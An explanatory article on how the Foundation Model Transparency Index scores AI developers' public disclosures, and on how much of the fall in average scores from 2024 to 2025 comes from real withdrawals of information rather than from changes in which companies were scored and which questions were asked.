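# Declining disclosure by frontier AI developers: transparency indices and what companies have stopped publishing

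## What AI developers publish about their models

Companies that build large AI models, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, publish documents about how they built a model, how well it performs, which risks they tested for and what customers may do with it. The companies decide for themselves how much to include on most of these subjects, and some researchers think they include less than they used to. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) wrote in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the first edition of a recurring index that scores developers, that transparency was already declining. They had no earlier scores to compare with, and their main example was the GPT-4 technical report, in which OpenAI declined to describe the model's size, data or training. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) did have earlier scores, and reported in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency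 Index* that the average had dropped.

Disclosure means information that a developer has made public, whether or not it is true, complete or reassuring. It does not include information that a developer gives to a regulator or a customer in confidence.

### What goes into a model and what comes out

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that one company trains at great expense and many others adapt to their own tasks. For example, Khan Academy used GPT-4 to build a tutor, Stripe used it to build a fraud-detection tool, and Morgan Stanley used it to build an internal chatbot. Bommasani and colleagues list data, computing hardware, energy, human labour and code as the ingredients of a foundation model.

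Developers get training data by taking existing public datasets, collecting web pages with automated programs called crawlers, buying licences from publishers, reusing material that customers type into their products, and generating text with other models. During training, software adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called parameters or weights, so that the model gets better at predicting this data. People, often contract workers, also write sample answers and rate the model's answers, and the developer trains the model further on their work.

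Training an AI model produces a file of weights. A company can let anyone download the file, or keep it on its own servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface. Either way, outsiders cannot tell from the finished model which books it was trained on, who labelled the examples or how much electricity the training took, so they depend on the developer to publish this information.

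### The documents

A technical report is a developer's paper, much like an academic article, on how it built a model and how the model performs. The fullest reports cover architecture, data, training stages and test results. Meta's report on Llama 2, for instance, set out the categories of risk the company had considered, from terrorism to unqualified medical advice, but Meta issued no technical report for Llama 4.

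*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model card, a record of one or two pages that it proposed anyone releasing a trained model should attach. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google. They were reacting to systems whose faults were discovered only after companies had deployed them, such as the commercial face-recognition software that failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT. Makers of electronic components supply datasheets with measured performance under different conditions, and machine learning had no equivalent.

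"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes a card with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats. Its central requirement is that developers report test results by group, for example by sex, by skin type and by the two combined, because a good overall average can hide a high error rate for some people. The paper includes example cards for two small, single-task models, one that detects smiles and one that detects toxic comments.

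The original model card proposal allowed developers to keep trade secrets. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that a developer might be unable to describe its training data, and in that case they asked for a minimum, such as how the data divides among relevant groups. They also wrote that the section on model details should not force anyone to reveal proprietary training techniques. A card can therefore omit training sources and still fit the proposal, and critics who want those sources are asking for more than it required.

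The proposal also came with no means of enforcement. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that developers would fill in cards because users would prefer well-documented models. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) offers some support for this. It analyzed about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and found that cards had a moderate effect on downloads. It is doubtful how far this finding applies to a company that sells access to a famous model and offers no download. Meanwhile, expectations of the card have grown. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a proposed standard for model releases, asks that the card cover risks and the measures against them, and moves the description of the data into a separate data card.

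A model card or system card is a document that a developer issues with a model to describe its uses, limits, test results and safety measures. OpenAI uses the term "system card", which fits a document that also covers the safeguards around a model. The GPT-4 system card described how human reviewers and automated classifiers look for misuse, and how the company warns, suspends or bans users who persist. Other developers use either term, with no firm distinction between them.

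Two other documents apply to more than one model. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It normally sets thresholds, which are levels of risk at which the company promises to take extra precautions or not release the model. Because a framework is a commitment about future conduct, readers need the later system cards to find out whether the company kept it. A usage policy, often called an "acceptable use policy", lists what customers may and may not do with a model. Companies are least likely to omit this document, and all 13 that Wan and colleagues scored in 2025 published their prohibited uses.

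Wan and colleagues note that many companies publish a card or technical report that omits basic facts about the model, such as its size and architecture. Most public data on model safety comes from developers' own tests, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The article reports on the launch of a rival data source by Gray Swan, a safety company that stands to benefit from this claim, but system cards are largely developers' accounts of their own work.

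### Who needs disclosure, and for what

Without documentation, researchers struggle to run experiments on commercial models and to check developers' claims. For example, a high test score means little if the model trained on the test questions, and outsiders cannot easily estimate this train-test overlap when the developer keeps the training data private. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* says that policymakers also need information about models to design rules, and that consumers need it to understand a model's limits or to seek redress for harm.

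Business customers need information about models for practical reasons. *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, gives the example of a law firm that uses AI to summarise contracts and has to know how the supplier stores them. A personnel department that tries out a model for sorting CVs needs to know how the supplier checked for bias. Buyers often cannot find out what kind of content a model was trained on, or how the supplier follows up problems after release. A large customer may be able to get answers in a private contract negotiation, but smaller ones have only the public documents.

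Authors, publishers, photographers and other rights holders want to know whether a developer used their work. Even a modest disclosure helps them. For example, website owners can keep out a company's crawler if they know its name and which opt-out signal the company accepts. Rights holders' interests conflict directly with the developer's here, because a list of sources may become evidence in a copyright suit.

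Regulators can sometimes demand documents in confidence, so they depend less on publication than legislators, journalists and the public, who usually have no such power. For these groups, timing matters as well as content. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) recounts that Google released the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers took up the matter, because the company had publicly committed to releasing such documents. A model card published weeks after launch is still a disclosure, but it comes too late for customers who had to decide on launch day.

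Some disclosures have a narrower readership. Anthropic publishes threat intelligence reports on misuse of its models that it has disrupted. One from September 2026 covered, among other cases, a system for monitoring roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali. The main intended readers are governments, security teams and other AI developers. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) use the report to argue that before companies publish more, they should work out whom a disclosure is for and which decision it should inform. (Wallace works for the Partnership on AI, whose disclosure recommendations the article discusses, and the Partnership is a client of Allison-Hope.) If they are right, counting published facts is an imperfect measure of how well the public is informed, because a missing energy figure and a missing bias test hurt different people.

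More disclosure does not guarantee better conduct. Bommasani and colleagues concede that a company can publish a great deal without changing its behavior, or publish harmless information to draw attention away from the rest.

### Transparency and openness

Wan and colleagues define transparency as public access to information and openness as public access to at least the model's weights, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. A model has open weights when anyone can download its learned parameters, even if its data and training methods are not public.

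A developer that keeps its model's weights private can still disclose more than one that releases them. Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, keeps the weights of its Palmyra X5 model private, but it disclosed how much computing power, energy and water the training took, and it scored 72 out of 100 in the 2025 index. The Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download its Qwen 3 model but scored only 26, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website. Alibaba earned no points for disclosures about the model's risks or about how people use it.

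When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can count the parameters, examine the architecture and run tests that the developer never ran. Partly for this reason, developers with open weights score higher on transparency, on average, than those without. But the weights don't show where the data came from, what the workers earned or which safety tests the company skipped, and an open developer can disclose as little about those subjects as a closed one.

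### Withdrawn, never published, or scored differently

A claim that disclosure is declining may rest on any of three different facts, only one of which is that a company tells the public less than before.

A withdrawal occurs when a developer publishes a detail for one model but not for a later one, even if the older document stays online. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of computing power for the model it was scored on. In 2025 it named no provider for its o3 model, although most of the scored companies disclosed this information. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) in 2024 and gave no figure in 2025. Wan and colleagues, who collected these examples, also found partial withdrawals. Meta had reported training an earlier model on 16,000 chips of a particular type, but for Llama 4 it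 gave only the type and the total hours of chip time, not the number of chips. Some withdrawals are too small to affect a score. AI21 Labs, for example, replaced exact counts of two kinds of processor with "about 1,500 processors" and an approximate split between manufacturers.

Other details were missing all along, and their absence is a good reason to call the industry opaque but not evidence that it has become more so. The amount of use each model gets is probably one of these details. Bommasani and colleagues found no developer that offered any form of usage reporting in 2023, and Wan and colleagues found none that gave detailed statistics on the amount of use in 2025. Anthropic had by then published an analysis of a million conversations with its Claude models, but it covers what people use the models for, not how much they use them. The two searches don't prove that no developer ever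 published such figures, because they were two years apart and covered different sets of companies. A finding from a single year is even weaker evidence. No company disclosed train-test overlap to the required standard in 2025, but the researchers had only just added that question, so the result doesn't show whether any company had disclosed it before.

Scores can fall even if every company publishes exactly what it did the year before. The index used to award a point for clearly describing several things a model can do. From 2025, it required a list of the capabilities the developer had specifically trained for in the last stages of its work. A company that submitted the same paragraph in both years could earn the point the first time and lose it the second. The average also depends on which companies are included. The 2025 edition included four companies for the first time, and all four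 scored in the bottom half, which lowered the average regardless of what the others did.

### Kinds of evidence

Comparing a company's documents for successive models gives the most direct evidence that it has stopped publishing a detail, but the documents seldom show why. Transparency indices are better for finding patterns because they cover many companies and subjects, but a change in the total score has to be broken down into its components before it can be called a decline in disclosure.

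Other sources can partly fill in what companies leave out. Court records can reveal facts that a developer has not published, particularly about training data, but only where somebody has sued and only on the points in dispute. Outsiders also estimate models' size or computing power, with wide margins of error.

Auditors can compare what a company promised in its safety framework with what it later published, and measure the time between an incident and its announcement. Legal duties to publish provide another test. When a new law makes a company publish a document it had not released voluntarily, it is hard to argue that the document was impossible to write.

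## How the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores a company

The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) is a list of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about what a company has made public. Each yes earns one point, and the total is the company's score out of 100. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT took about a year to produce the 2025 edition.

### The procedure in 2025

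The team drew up the indicators between January and March 2025. Each one has a name, a one-line definition, notes on what a company must disclose, and a sample answer that would earn the point. The 34 upstream indicators cover what goes into a model, including 20 on data and nine on computing power. The 30 model indicators cover the model's design, abilities, risks and release. The 36 downstream indicators cover how people use the model, what the company allows and how it deals with problems after release. An advisory board and three outside reviewers commented on the list before the team approached any company.

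In late April, Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to each write a report answering all 100 questions about one flagship model. Seven agreed. Each chose its flagship with the team, based on the resources used to build it, its capabilities and its effect on society. The team then added six companies that had not agreed but seemed too important to leave out. Anthropic and xAI were at the technical frontier, Alibaba and DeepSeek were leading Chinese developers, Midjourney represented image models and Mistral represented Europe.

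Ten companies received no score. Of those that declined, one said it did not see itself as an AI developer, another said this type of transparency did not suit a company selling to businesses, and a third said its staff were too busy. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined, so the average describes 13 companies rather than the whole industry.

The choice of flagship alone can determine whether a company earns a point. Mistral has released models with open weights, but in 2025 the team scored it on Medium 3, which is closed, so Mistral could not earn the point for open weights.

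The seven participating companies had four weeks to write their reports, or up to six if they asked for more time. For the other six companies, team members searched company websites, code repositories, model cards, research papers and filings with regulators, and wrote the reports themselves. Only the company's own statements count as evidence, so if a newspaper discovers where a developer bought its data, the developer gets no credit until it confirms the story.

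Two team members then independently scored all 1,300 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 89.4% of them and settled the other 138 by discussion. Agreement was about 85% in the two earlier editions. These percentages slightly overstate how consistent the scoring was, because two people who assigned points at random would also agree about half the time or more.

Every company, including those that had not written a report, then received its draft scores and had a week to send a first response. Many exchanged long emails with the team or arranged video meetings. On average, companies corrected, clarified or added to their answers on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.7 points, almost a quarter of the final average of 40.7. AI21 Labs gained the most, with 19 points. A few of the changes came from the team applying its standards more consistently rather than from the companies' arguments.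 Letting companies reply corrects oversights, but it also favours those with staff to spare for the correspondence.

### How the earlier editions worked

In 2023, Bommasani and colleagues used only information that companies had already published, and searched for it with a fixed procedure. They sent the draft scores to all ten companies. All ten responded, and eight contested some of their scores.

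*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) followed about six months later. It scored 14 developers on the same 100 indicators, but this time the companies had to submit reports. These reports could include previously unpublished information, which each company provided for an average of 16.6 indicators. This new information accounted for roughly half of the points received by AI21 Labs, Writer and the German developer Aleph Alpha. Some of it only stated that a company did not do something. For example, several companies earned points on data labour by stating that they had used no human workers to create training data.

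| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who wrote the reports | Index team | Companies | Companies (7), index team (6) |
| Upstream, model and downstream indicators | 32, 33, 35 | 32, 33, 35 | 34, 30, 36 |
| Agreement between scorers | 85.2% | 85.3% | 89.4% |

All the companies scored in 2024 had chosen to take part. The 2025 edition also scores companies that did not participate, because far fewer agreed to write a report. Bommasani and colleagues say that 74% of the companies they contacted did so in 2024, and 30% in 2025. They also rewrote the list of indicators for 2025 and kept only nine unchanged, which complicates any comparison with earlier scores.

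### Two indicators from definition to point

One upstream indicator covers how much computing power the company used in the final training run, which produces the finished model. A separate indicator covers earlier experiments. Computing power is usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). For the final run, the indicator calls for a figure like the 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP that AI21 Labs reported in 2024. In 2025 AI21 Labs gave no figure and earned no point.

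Wan and colleagues awarded this point only to IBM and Writer. Google said it supports the calculation method of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, but withheld the number because competitors could combine it with other details and work out its approach. Explaining why a number is withheld does not earn the point, however reasonable the explanation. Meta disclosed its total chip hours for Llama 4, which would allow a rough estimate, but that did not earn the point either.

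A company could previously meet the indicator on capabilities with "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities". Wan and colleagues raised the standard because companies could meet it with useless statements, such as that a language model can do "text generation". Companies must now disclose the capabilities "specifically optimized for during post-training". Post-training develops particular skills and behaviour after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge and varied body of data.

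A company that writes that its model is good at coding, translation and summarising would earn the point under the old wording but not under the new one, because the company may only have noticed these skills after pretraining. It would now have to write, for instance, that it used post-training to teach the model to repair faulty code and operate a web browser. Seven of the 13 companies met the new standard. The others tended to list their model's strengths without making clear whether they had trained for them.

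The new question is more useful to a reader who wants to know what the developer was trying to build. But in both examples a company gets either one point or none, so a partial answer, such as Meta's chip hours, scores the same as no answer.

### Points for information a company lacks

Some developers cannot answer every question. A company that rents computers from a cloud provider may never learn how much electricity its training run used. Since 2025, such a company has earned the point if it says that it lacks the information and names the party that holds it. The team generally also awards the point if a contract forbids disclosure, provided the company is clear about the contract.

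A company that lacks the figures has to say so outright. Wan and colleagues quote an answer in which AI21 Labs noted that its cloud providers run sustainability programmes and linked to their web pages. The company did not say that it could not obtain the figures, and it earned no points for energy, carbon or water.

Giving companies points for explaining why they lack information is fair to smaller developers and helps regulators learn whom to ask, but a point no longer guarantees that the public has the information. In 2025, Writer earned all five points for usage data, including one for the amount of usage, though no company published detailed statistics on that. Writer probably earned that point by disclosing that it lacks key information from the businesses that deploy its models. The score doesn't distinguish a published figure from an explanation of why there is none, so a reader has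 to open the company's report. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) collects all 13 companies' reports.

### An AI agent as a second searcher

Searching for evidence by hand took the team weeks, so Wan and colleagues tried an AI agent, a program in which a language model searches the web and reads documents with little supervision. They built it on Anthropic's Claude 4 and used it to investigate the six companies that had not written reports. For each indicator, the agent could run up to ten searches of the company's official pages and extract the text of any PDF it found. Team members also searched for evidence on these companies and compared their findings with the agent's.

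On average, the agent found relevant material that the humans had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed material that they had found on eight. It did better than the humans on five of the six companies and equally well on Alibaba. The humans were better at upstream questions, where the facts are deep in a few technical documents, while the agent was better at downstream questions, where they are scattered over many pages. The agent also returned much irrelevant material that looked relevant, so experts had to check everything it found. The team used the evidence but decided every score itself.

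Anthropic, whose model ran the search, was one of the six companies. The agent found extra material on 13 indicators for Anthropic, exactly the average, so it does not seem to have favoured the company.

The trial also indicates roughly how much a careful human search can miss. In 2023 the team relied entirely on such a search, so some companies may have scored lower than their published documents deserved. The shortfall is probably smaller than 13 points, because extra material doesn't always satisfy an indicator and the companies could point out omissions.

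### Weights, truth and effort

Every indicator is worth one point, so a company can make up for disclosing nothing on one subject by disclosing a lot on another. In 2025 Anthropic earned all 14 points for its acceptable use policy, its policy on model behaviour and its safeguards for downstream use, but none of the 14 points for computing power and the properties of its training data. A company with the opposite record would get the same 14 points. Anthropic's record might satisfy a business worried about misuse, but it would not satisfy an author worried about copying.

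The team also sets each subject's weight by deciding how many indicators to write about it. Computing power has nine indicators and whistleblower protection has one, and no formula shows that this ratio is right. Any other weighting would also be open to dispute, but the team publishes results by subject, so readers can apply their own weights.

The team awards points by comparing what a company has written with the definition of each indicator. It does not inspect training data or repeat safety tests, so a point does not show that the company's statement is true. A company can also earn a point for disclosing poor results. IBM, for example, reported how its model scored on seven kinds of harm, such as violence and leaks of personal data. The results were between 0.81 and 0.87 on a scale where higher is better, but much worse results could have earned the same point, because a company earns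 it by testing before release and publishing the results on time.

Some indicators measure a company's practices as well as its disclosure. A company gets the point for open weights only if it releases them, and the point for a bug bounty only if it runs a public scheme that rewards people for reporting flaws. As these indicators are worded, a developer that openly says it does neither earns neither point, even though it is being transparent.

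Scores also depend heavily on who writes the report. In 2025, the seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged about 54 points, while the six whose reports the team wrote averaged 25. IBM's score of 95 explains part of the gap, but without IBM the first group still averages about 47.

Wan and colleagues offer two explanations for why companies that wrote their own reports scored higher. First, these companies can disclose facts that no outsider could find, such as an organisation chart. For 59% of the upstream indicators, only these companies earned the point. Second, the companies that didn't write reports may be less open in general. To test this, they compared the two groups on six indicators that depend on something public by nature, such as downloadable weights or terms of use. The companies that wrote reports earned 4.6 of these points on average, and the others earned 3.5.

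All 13 companies earned two of the six points, which makes that gap look smaller than it is. On the other four indicators the averages are 2.6 and 1.5, so real differences in openness may explain a good part of the gap in total scores. Writing a report doesn't guarantee a high score. Anthropic, which didn't write one but engaged at length with the team's draft, finished ahead of Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta, which all did.

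The researchers declare several ties to AI companies. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead authors, joined Google in October 2025. According to the paper, the team had settled all the scores by then, he had no further part in the project, and a colleague reviewed his contributions. Percy Liang co-founded Together AI and consulted for Microsoft until 2023. Two others once worked or interned at Meta or Google. The Stanford centres that house the index have partnerships with Google and with IBM, which scored highest. The paper states that these ties did not affect the results. Outsiders can partly check this because the team publishes the evidence behind its scores, but they cannot see the emails and meetings in which companies argued for more points.

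### The EleutherAI critique and later changes

The most detailed criticism of the index was published in October 2023, the same month as the first edition, on the blog of EleutherAI, a group that develops open models for research. In *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) argued that the index misrepresented what transparency is. All four critics had worked on BLOOMZ, a research model that the index scored under Hugging Face's name, or belonged to institutions that had. They rescored BLOOMZ and gave it 85, while the highest official score for any model was 54.

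The critics quote two replies from the index team. Later editions changed several of the things the critics had objected to. Wan and colleagues attribute these changes to conversations with companies, new developments in AI and lessons from the first two editions. They do not mention the critique, but its first author, Nathan Lambert, was one of the three outside reviewers of the 2025 indicators.

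The critics mainly objected that the index measured how well a company documents a commercial service. BLOOMZ lost points for not stating which users it prohibited, although the critics said its licence covered this. They counted more than ten questions that made no sense for a freely downloadable research model. In his newsletter Interconnects (2023), Lambert instead defined transparency as "openness in good faith".

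The 2025 edition is presented as a measure of companies and leaves out universities and non-profit developers, because their practices differ from those of businesses. This avoids judging research projects by unsuitable criteria, but it does not bring the index closer to the critics' idea of transparency.

Critics at EleutherAI argued that the index gives too few points for access to data and model weights. Researchers generally call a model transparent when its data, weights and evaluation methods are open to them. The critics estimated that a model that focused on these things could score as low as 30, while GPT-4 received 48. Access to weights and data was worth three points in total. The index team replied that a developer releasing its weights could score on six indicators. The critics found that GPT-4 had earned five of those six, even though its weights are private.

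Releasing a model's weights still earns only one point directly in 2025, but the standards for describing a model are stricter. In 2023 OpenAI earned half the points for basic facts about its model, which the critics thought absurd because it had disclosed so little. In 2025 a company must disclose all the basic properties, including size and architecture, to earn a single point, and OpenAI earned no points for information about its model.

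The critics found that the index's team had overlooked information in the BLOOMZ paper and model card, such as who owned the computers, and had given no credit for it. Since 2024, companies that take part have supplied their own evidence, which reduces the risk of such errors. The risk remains for companies that don't take part, as the trial with the AI agent showed.

Developers that rent computers may not know their energy use, and the critics thought it unfair to mark them down for this. The 2025 rule on missing information addresses this objection. The critics also complained that BLOOMZ lost points for having no policy on user data, even though nobody collected any. The index team replied that it would award these points to a developer that stated it did not store or sell such data. The critics thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to deny in advance every practice they might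 be accused of.

The critics also objected to an indicator on summaries of government inquiries, under which developers that had never received an inquiry got no point unless they said so. The 2025 list no longer includes it. The list still includes an indicator on methods for detecting model-generated text or images, although the critics had argued that no reliable method existed for text and that the indicator would encourage companies to oversell bad ones.

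Several pairs of questions in the 2023 index were two levels of one question, such as whether a company had tested for a harm and whether outsiders could reproduce the test. The critics argued that this gave some subjects extra weight. They also wanted the team to show where scorers had disagreed and to publish how much companies had changed their scores by objecting. Wan and colleagues merged some of the overlapping questions and report the average effect of the companies' replies, but they still count testing and reproducibility separately and give no margins of error for the scores.

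Critics writing for EleutherAI called the index mostly a "pay-to-win game", because a large company could hire people to write a paragraph for every indicator without revealing anything of value. Bommasani and colleagues had themselves warned in the first edition that companies can turn transparency into a game. In 2025 the team made it harder to earn points with vague statements, but it also began giving companies a sample answer for each indicator. Almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of the samples, much as the critics had feared. But they also include specific facts that few or no other companies gave, such as what its model cost to build and where it licensed data.

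## Scores from 2023 to 2025 and what caused the fall

The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40.69 in December 2025. The 2025 edition appears to be the latest, and Exame still treated it as current in mid-October 2026. The 2026 paper by Wan and colleagues in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* covers this same edition.

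Some press reports treat the 17-point drop as a direct measure of how much less companies disclose. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), an article about Stanford's yearly AI Index report, cites the two averages as evidence that disclosure has declined overall. Exame, by contrast, warned readers that the criteria had changed.

Besides the change in criteria, some companies left the index between the two editions and others joined, every returning company put forward a newer model, and fewer companies wrote their own reports.

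### Scores by company

The table shows the 13 companies scored in 2025. The averages in the last row also include companies that appeared only in earlier editions.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
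| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 | – |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 | – |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 | – |
| xAI | – | – | 14 | – |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 57.93 | 40.69 | −17.24 |

Wan and colleagues give two different 2025 scores for Anthropic, 43 and 46, and two for Meta, 28 and 31. The table uses 46 and 31 because only these fit the published average. With them, the 13 scores total 529 and average 40.69. With the lower figures, the average would be 40.23. The two sets of scores may be why the paper's summary gives the average as 40, while Bommasani and colleagues give it as 41 on the project's website. The choice doesn't affect any company's rank.

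Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth. AI21 Labs rose from fifth to first, and Anthropic from fourth to second.

### Why scores were so high in 2024

The 2023 and 2024 indices used the same 100 questions and standards, so the 21-point rise did not come from an easier test. The choice of companies also had little effect, since the eight developers scored in both years gained 19 points on average, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

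Three of the eight developers were scored on the same model both times. AI21 Labs gained 50 points for its Jurassic-2 model, Meta gained six for Llama 2, and OpenAI gained one for GPT-4. OpenAI's only new disclosure was that it had taken down a tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was not accurate enough. Because the model and the questions had not changed, AI21 Labs' 50 points must have come from information that the company supplied or that the team had missed in its 2023 search.

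Information that companies first published during the 2024 scoring process added 14.2 points to that year's average score. Subtracting those points leaves an average of about 44, much closer to the averages of the other two years.

Companies made these public disclosures because researchers had asked, and each company's disclosures covered only one model. By 2025 all nine returning companies had a new flagship. To keep its points, a company had to collect the same kinds of information about the new model and again get permission to release it. Large companies told the index team in 2024 that this was a considerable burden because they had to consult lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives.

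Although scores rose in 2024, the share of points that companies earned for giving outsiders access to training data fell from 20% to 7%. In the paper reporting the rise, the researchers also wrote that transparency had been declining for several years and was unlikely to recover soon.

### How much of the fall comes from the choice of companies

The 17-point fall can be split between the companies that left, those that stayed and those that joined. The split below is calculated from the published scores, and Wan and colleagues do not present it in this form.

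| Step | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the five companies that left after 2024 | 57.93 | 55.33 | −2.60 |
| Replace the 2024 scores of the nine that stayed with their 2025 scores | 55.33 | 49.22 | −6.11 |
| Add the four companies that joined in 2025 | 49.22 | 40.69 | −8.53 |
| Total | 57.93 | 40.69 | −17.24 |

The five companies that left the index after 2024 had averaged 62.6 points that year, or 313 of the 811 points shared by all 14 companies. The four that joined in 2025 averaged only 21.5. Those that left included the highest scorer of 2024, the partnership of Hugging Face, ServiceNow and the research collaboration BigCode, which earned 85 points for its coding model StarCoder, and the lowest, the American start-up Adept, with 33. The others were Aleph Alpha, Microsoft and Stability AI, a British developer of image and video models.

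Almost two thirds of the fall therefore comes from the change in which companies were scored. The low scores of the four newcomers, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Midjourney and xAI, show that these prominent developers publish very little. But the index has no earlier scores for them, so it can't show whether they used to publish more.

The remaining six points are an average of very different results. Seven of the nine companies lost a total of 102 points, while IBM and Writer together gained 47. Mistral and Meta accounted for 66 of the points lost, and without them the average would have risen slightly, from 54.7 to 56.3. If IBM and Writer were excluded instead, the average would have dropped from 54.0 to 39.4.

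The losses at Amazon (two points), Anthropic (five) and Google (six) are too small to mean much. In 2025, companies' replies to their draft scores raised the average by almost ten points, so a difference of this size could depend on how much effort a company put into its replies. The losses at OpenAI, Meta and Mistral are harder to explain this way.

The six companies scored in all three years averaged 35.8 in 2023, 53.8 in 2024 and 43.0 in 2025. The gain since 2023 comes mainly from AI21 Labs and Amazon, which started with very low scores. The average of the other four, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, fell from 44.5 in 2023 to 38.3 in 2025.

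All of the six except AI21 Labs belong to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association. These five companies averaged 38.0 in 2023, rose to 49.6 in 2024 and fell back to 38.4 in 2025, with every one of them losing points between 2024 and 2025. Their average summarizes the largest American developers better than the overall average does.

### How much comes from the questions

Even scores for the same companies aren't directly comparable across years, because the indicators changed. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 came from rewriting, splitting or merging old ones, and only nine stayed the same.

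From 2024 to 2025, the share of points that companies earned fell in all three groups of indicators: from 46% to 27% for upstream indicators, from 61% to 46% for model indicators, and from 65% to 49% for downstream indicators. Either a general decline in disclosure or a harder test could produce this pattern.

Companies earned 89% of the points for capabilities in 2024 and 40% in 2025, largely because of the questions asked. Twelve of the 13 companies still published tests of what their models could do, but the other questions were hard. No company earned the point for train-test overlap, and only seven met the stricter standard for listing capabilities. The remaining question required the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the company's tests, and only AI21 Labs and IBM supplied them. Earlier editions had been vague about what counted as repeatable.

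Some companies also lost points because the index merged indicators. The old index had six indicators for basic facts about a model: its inputs, outputs, components, size, and architecture, and whether its documentation is in one place. The 2025 index combines the first five into a single all-or-nothing indicator. OpenAI had earned three of the six old points for GPT-4. If it published the same kinds of facts about o3, it lost those three points, about a fifth of its total loss, without disclosing any less.

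Other changes made points easier to get. Companies now have to name only their five largest sources of each type of data, instead of all of them. They can also earn points by explaining that another party holds the information. In 2024 no company earned a point for reporting which market sectors or individuals its model affected, how much people used it, or in which countries they used it. Companies earned 15% of the available points on the old indicators about the effects of models and 29% on the rewritten ones in 2025, even though the overall average fell.

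The real decline could therefore be larger or smaller than six points, but it is probably smaller, because the team deliberately raised several standards. The best way to find out would be to score the 2024 reports on the 2025 questions, or to compare the nine companies' scores on only the nine unchanged indicators, but Wan and colleagues give neither result. They do compare the same set of companies, and they acknowledge that changes in indicators, reporting and flagship models may also have contributed to the fall.

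Companies earned 17% of the points on computing power in 2023, 51% in 2024 and 26% in 2025. The nine companies that stayed earned about 30% in 2025, so the newcomers explain only a little of the drop. Some of the rest comes from the loss of companies that left, including the StarCoder partnership, which had earned every upstream point in 2024. Some also comes from added questions that few companies could answer. The drop is still better evidence of a real decline than the fall in the total score, because the indicators on computing power stayed largely the same.

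### What companies stopped disclosing

The strongest evidence in the index comes from Wan and colleagues' comparison of each company's own disclosures on the same subject in 2024 and 2025, which avoids most of the problems with scores. Their table of five examples is reproduced here with the models added.

| Company | Subject | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Size of training data | 1.2 trillion tokens (Jurassic-2) | No figure (Jamba 1.6) |
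| OpenAI | Provider of computing power | Microsoft Azure (GPT-4) | No provider named (o3) |
| Amazon | How it handles new versions | Numbered versions, with notice of new ones and time to switch (Titan Text Express) | Procedure not public, but each model has a stated lifecycle stage (Nova Premier) |
| Meta | Type and amount of hardware | 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips (Llama 2) | Nvidia H100 chips for 7.38 million chip hours, number of chips not given (Llama 4) |
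| Mistral | Open weights | Anyone can download the weights (Mistral 7B) | Weights not available (Medium 3) |

All five examples compare an older model with a newer one, but the change of model explains some of them better than others. AI21 Labs could still have disclosed the size of its training data for its newer model, and OpenAI could still have disclosed information about the computers it used, so these two are clear withdrawals. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its data even as it moved from a closed flagship model to one with open weights.

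Meta has withdrawn only some of its information about chip use. It publishes total chip hours, which are useful, but readers can't work out from them how many chips Meta used at once, because the same total could come from many chips running briefly or fewer running longer.

Amazon's newer model may be part of the reason, since Titan and Nova are separate model families and Amazon could have different procedures for them. Customers can still look up a Nova model's lifecycle stage on Bedrock, Amazon's platform for AI models, but they have lost useful information. Amazon had told Titan customers that a new version might perform differently in their applications and that they would get time to move to it.

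Mistral's row differs from the rest because it reflects the choice of flagship model. The company hid nothing about its weights in 2025 and said plainly that Medium 3 was closed. Mistral became less open with the model it was scored on, but this row is not evidence that it withdrew information.

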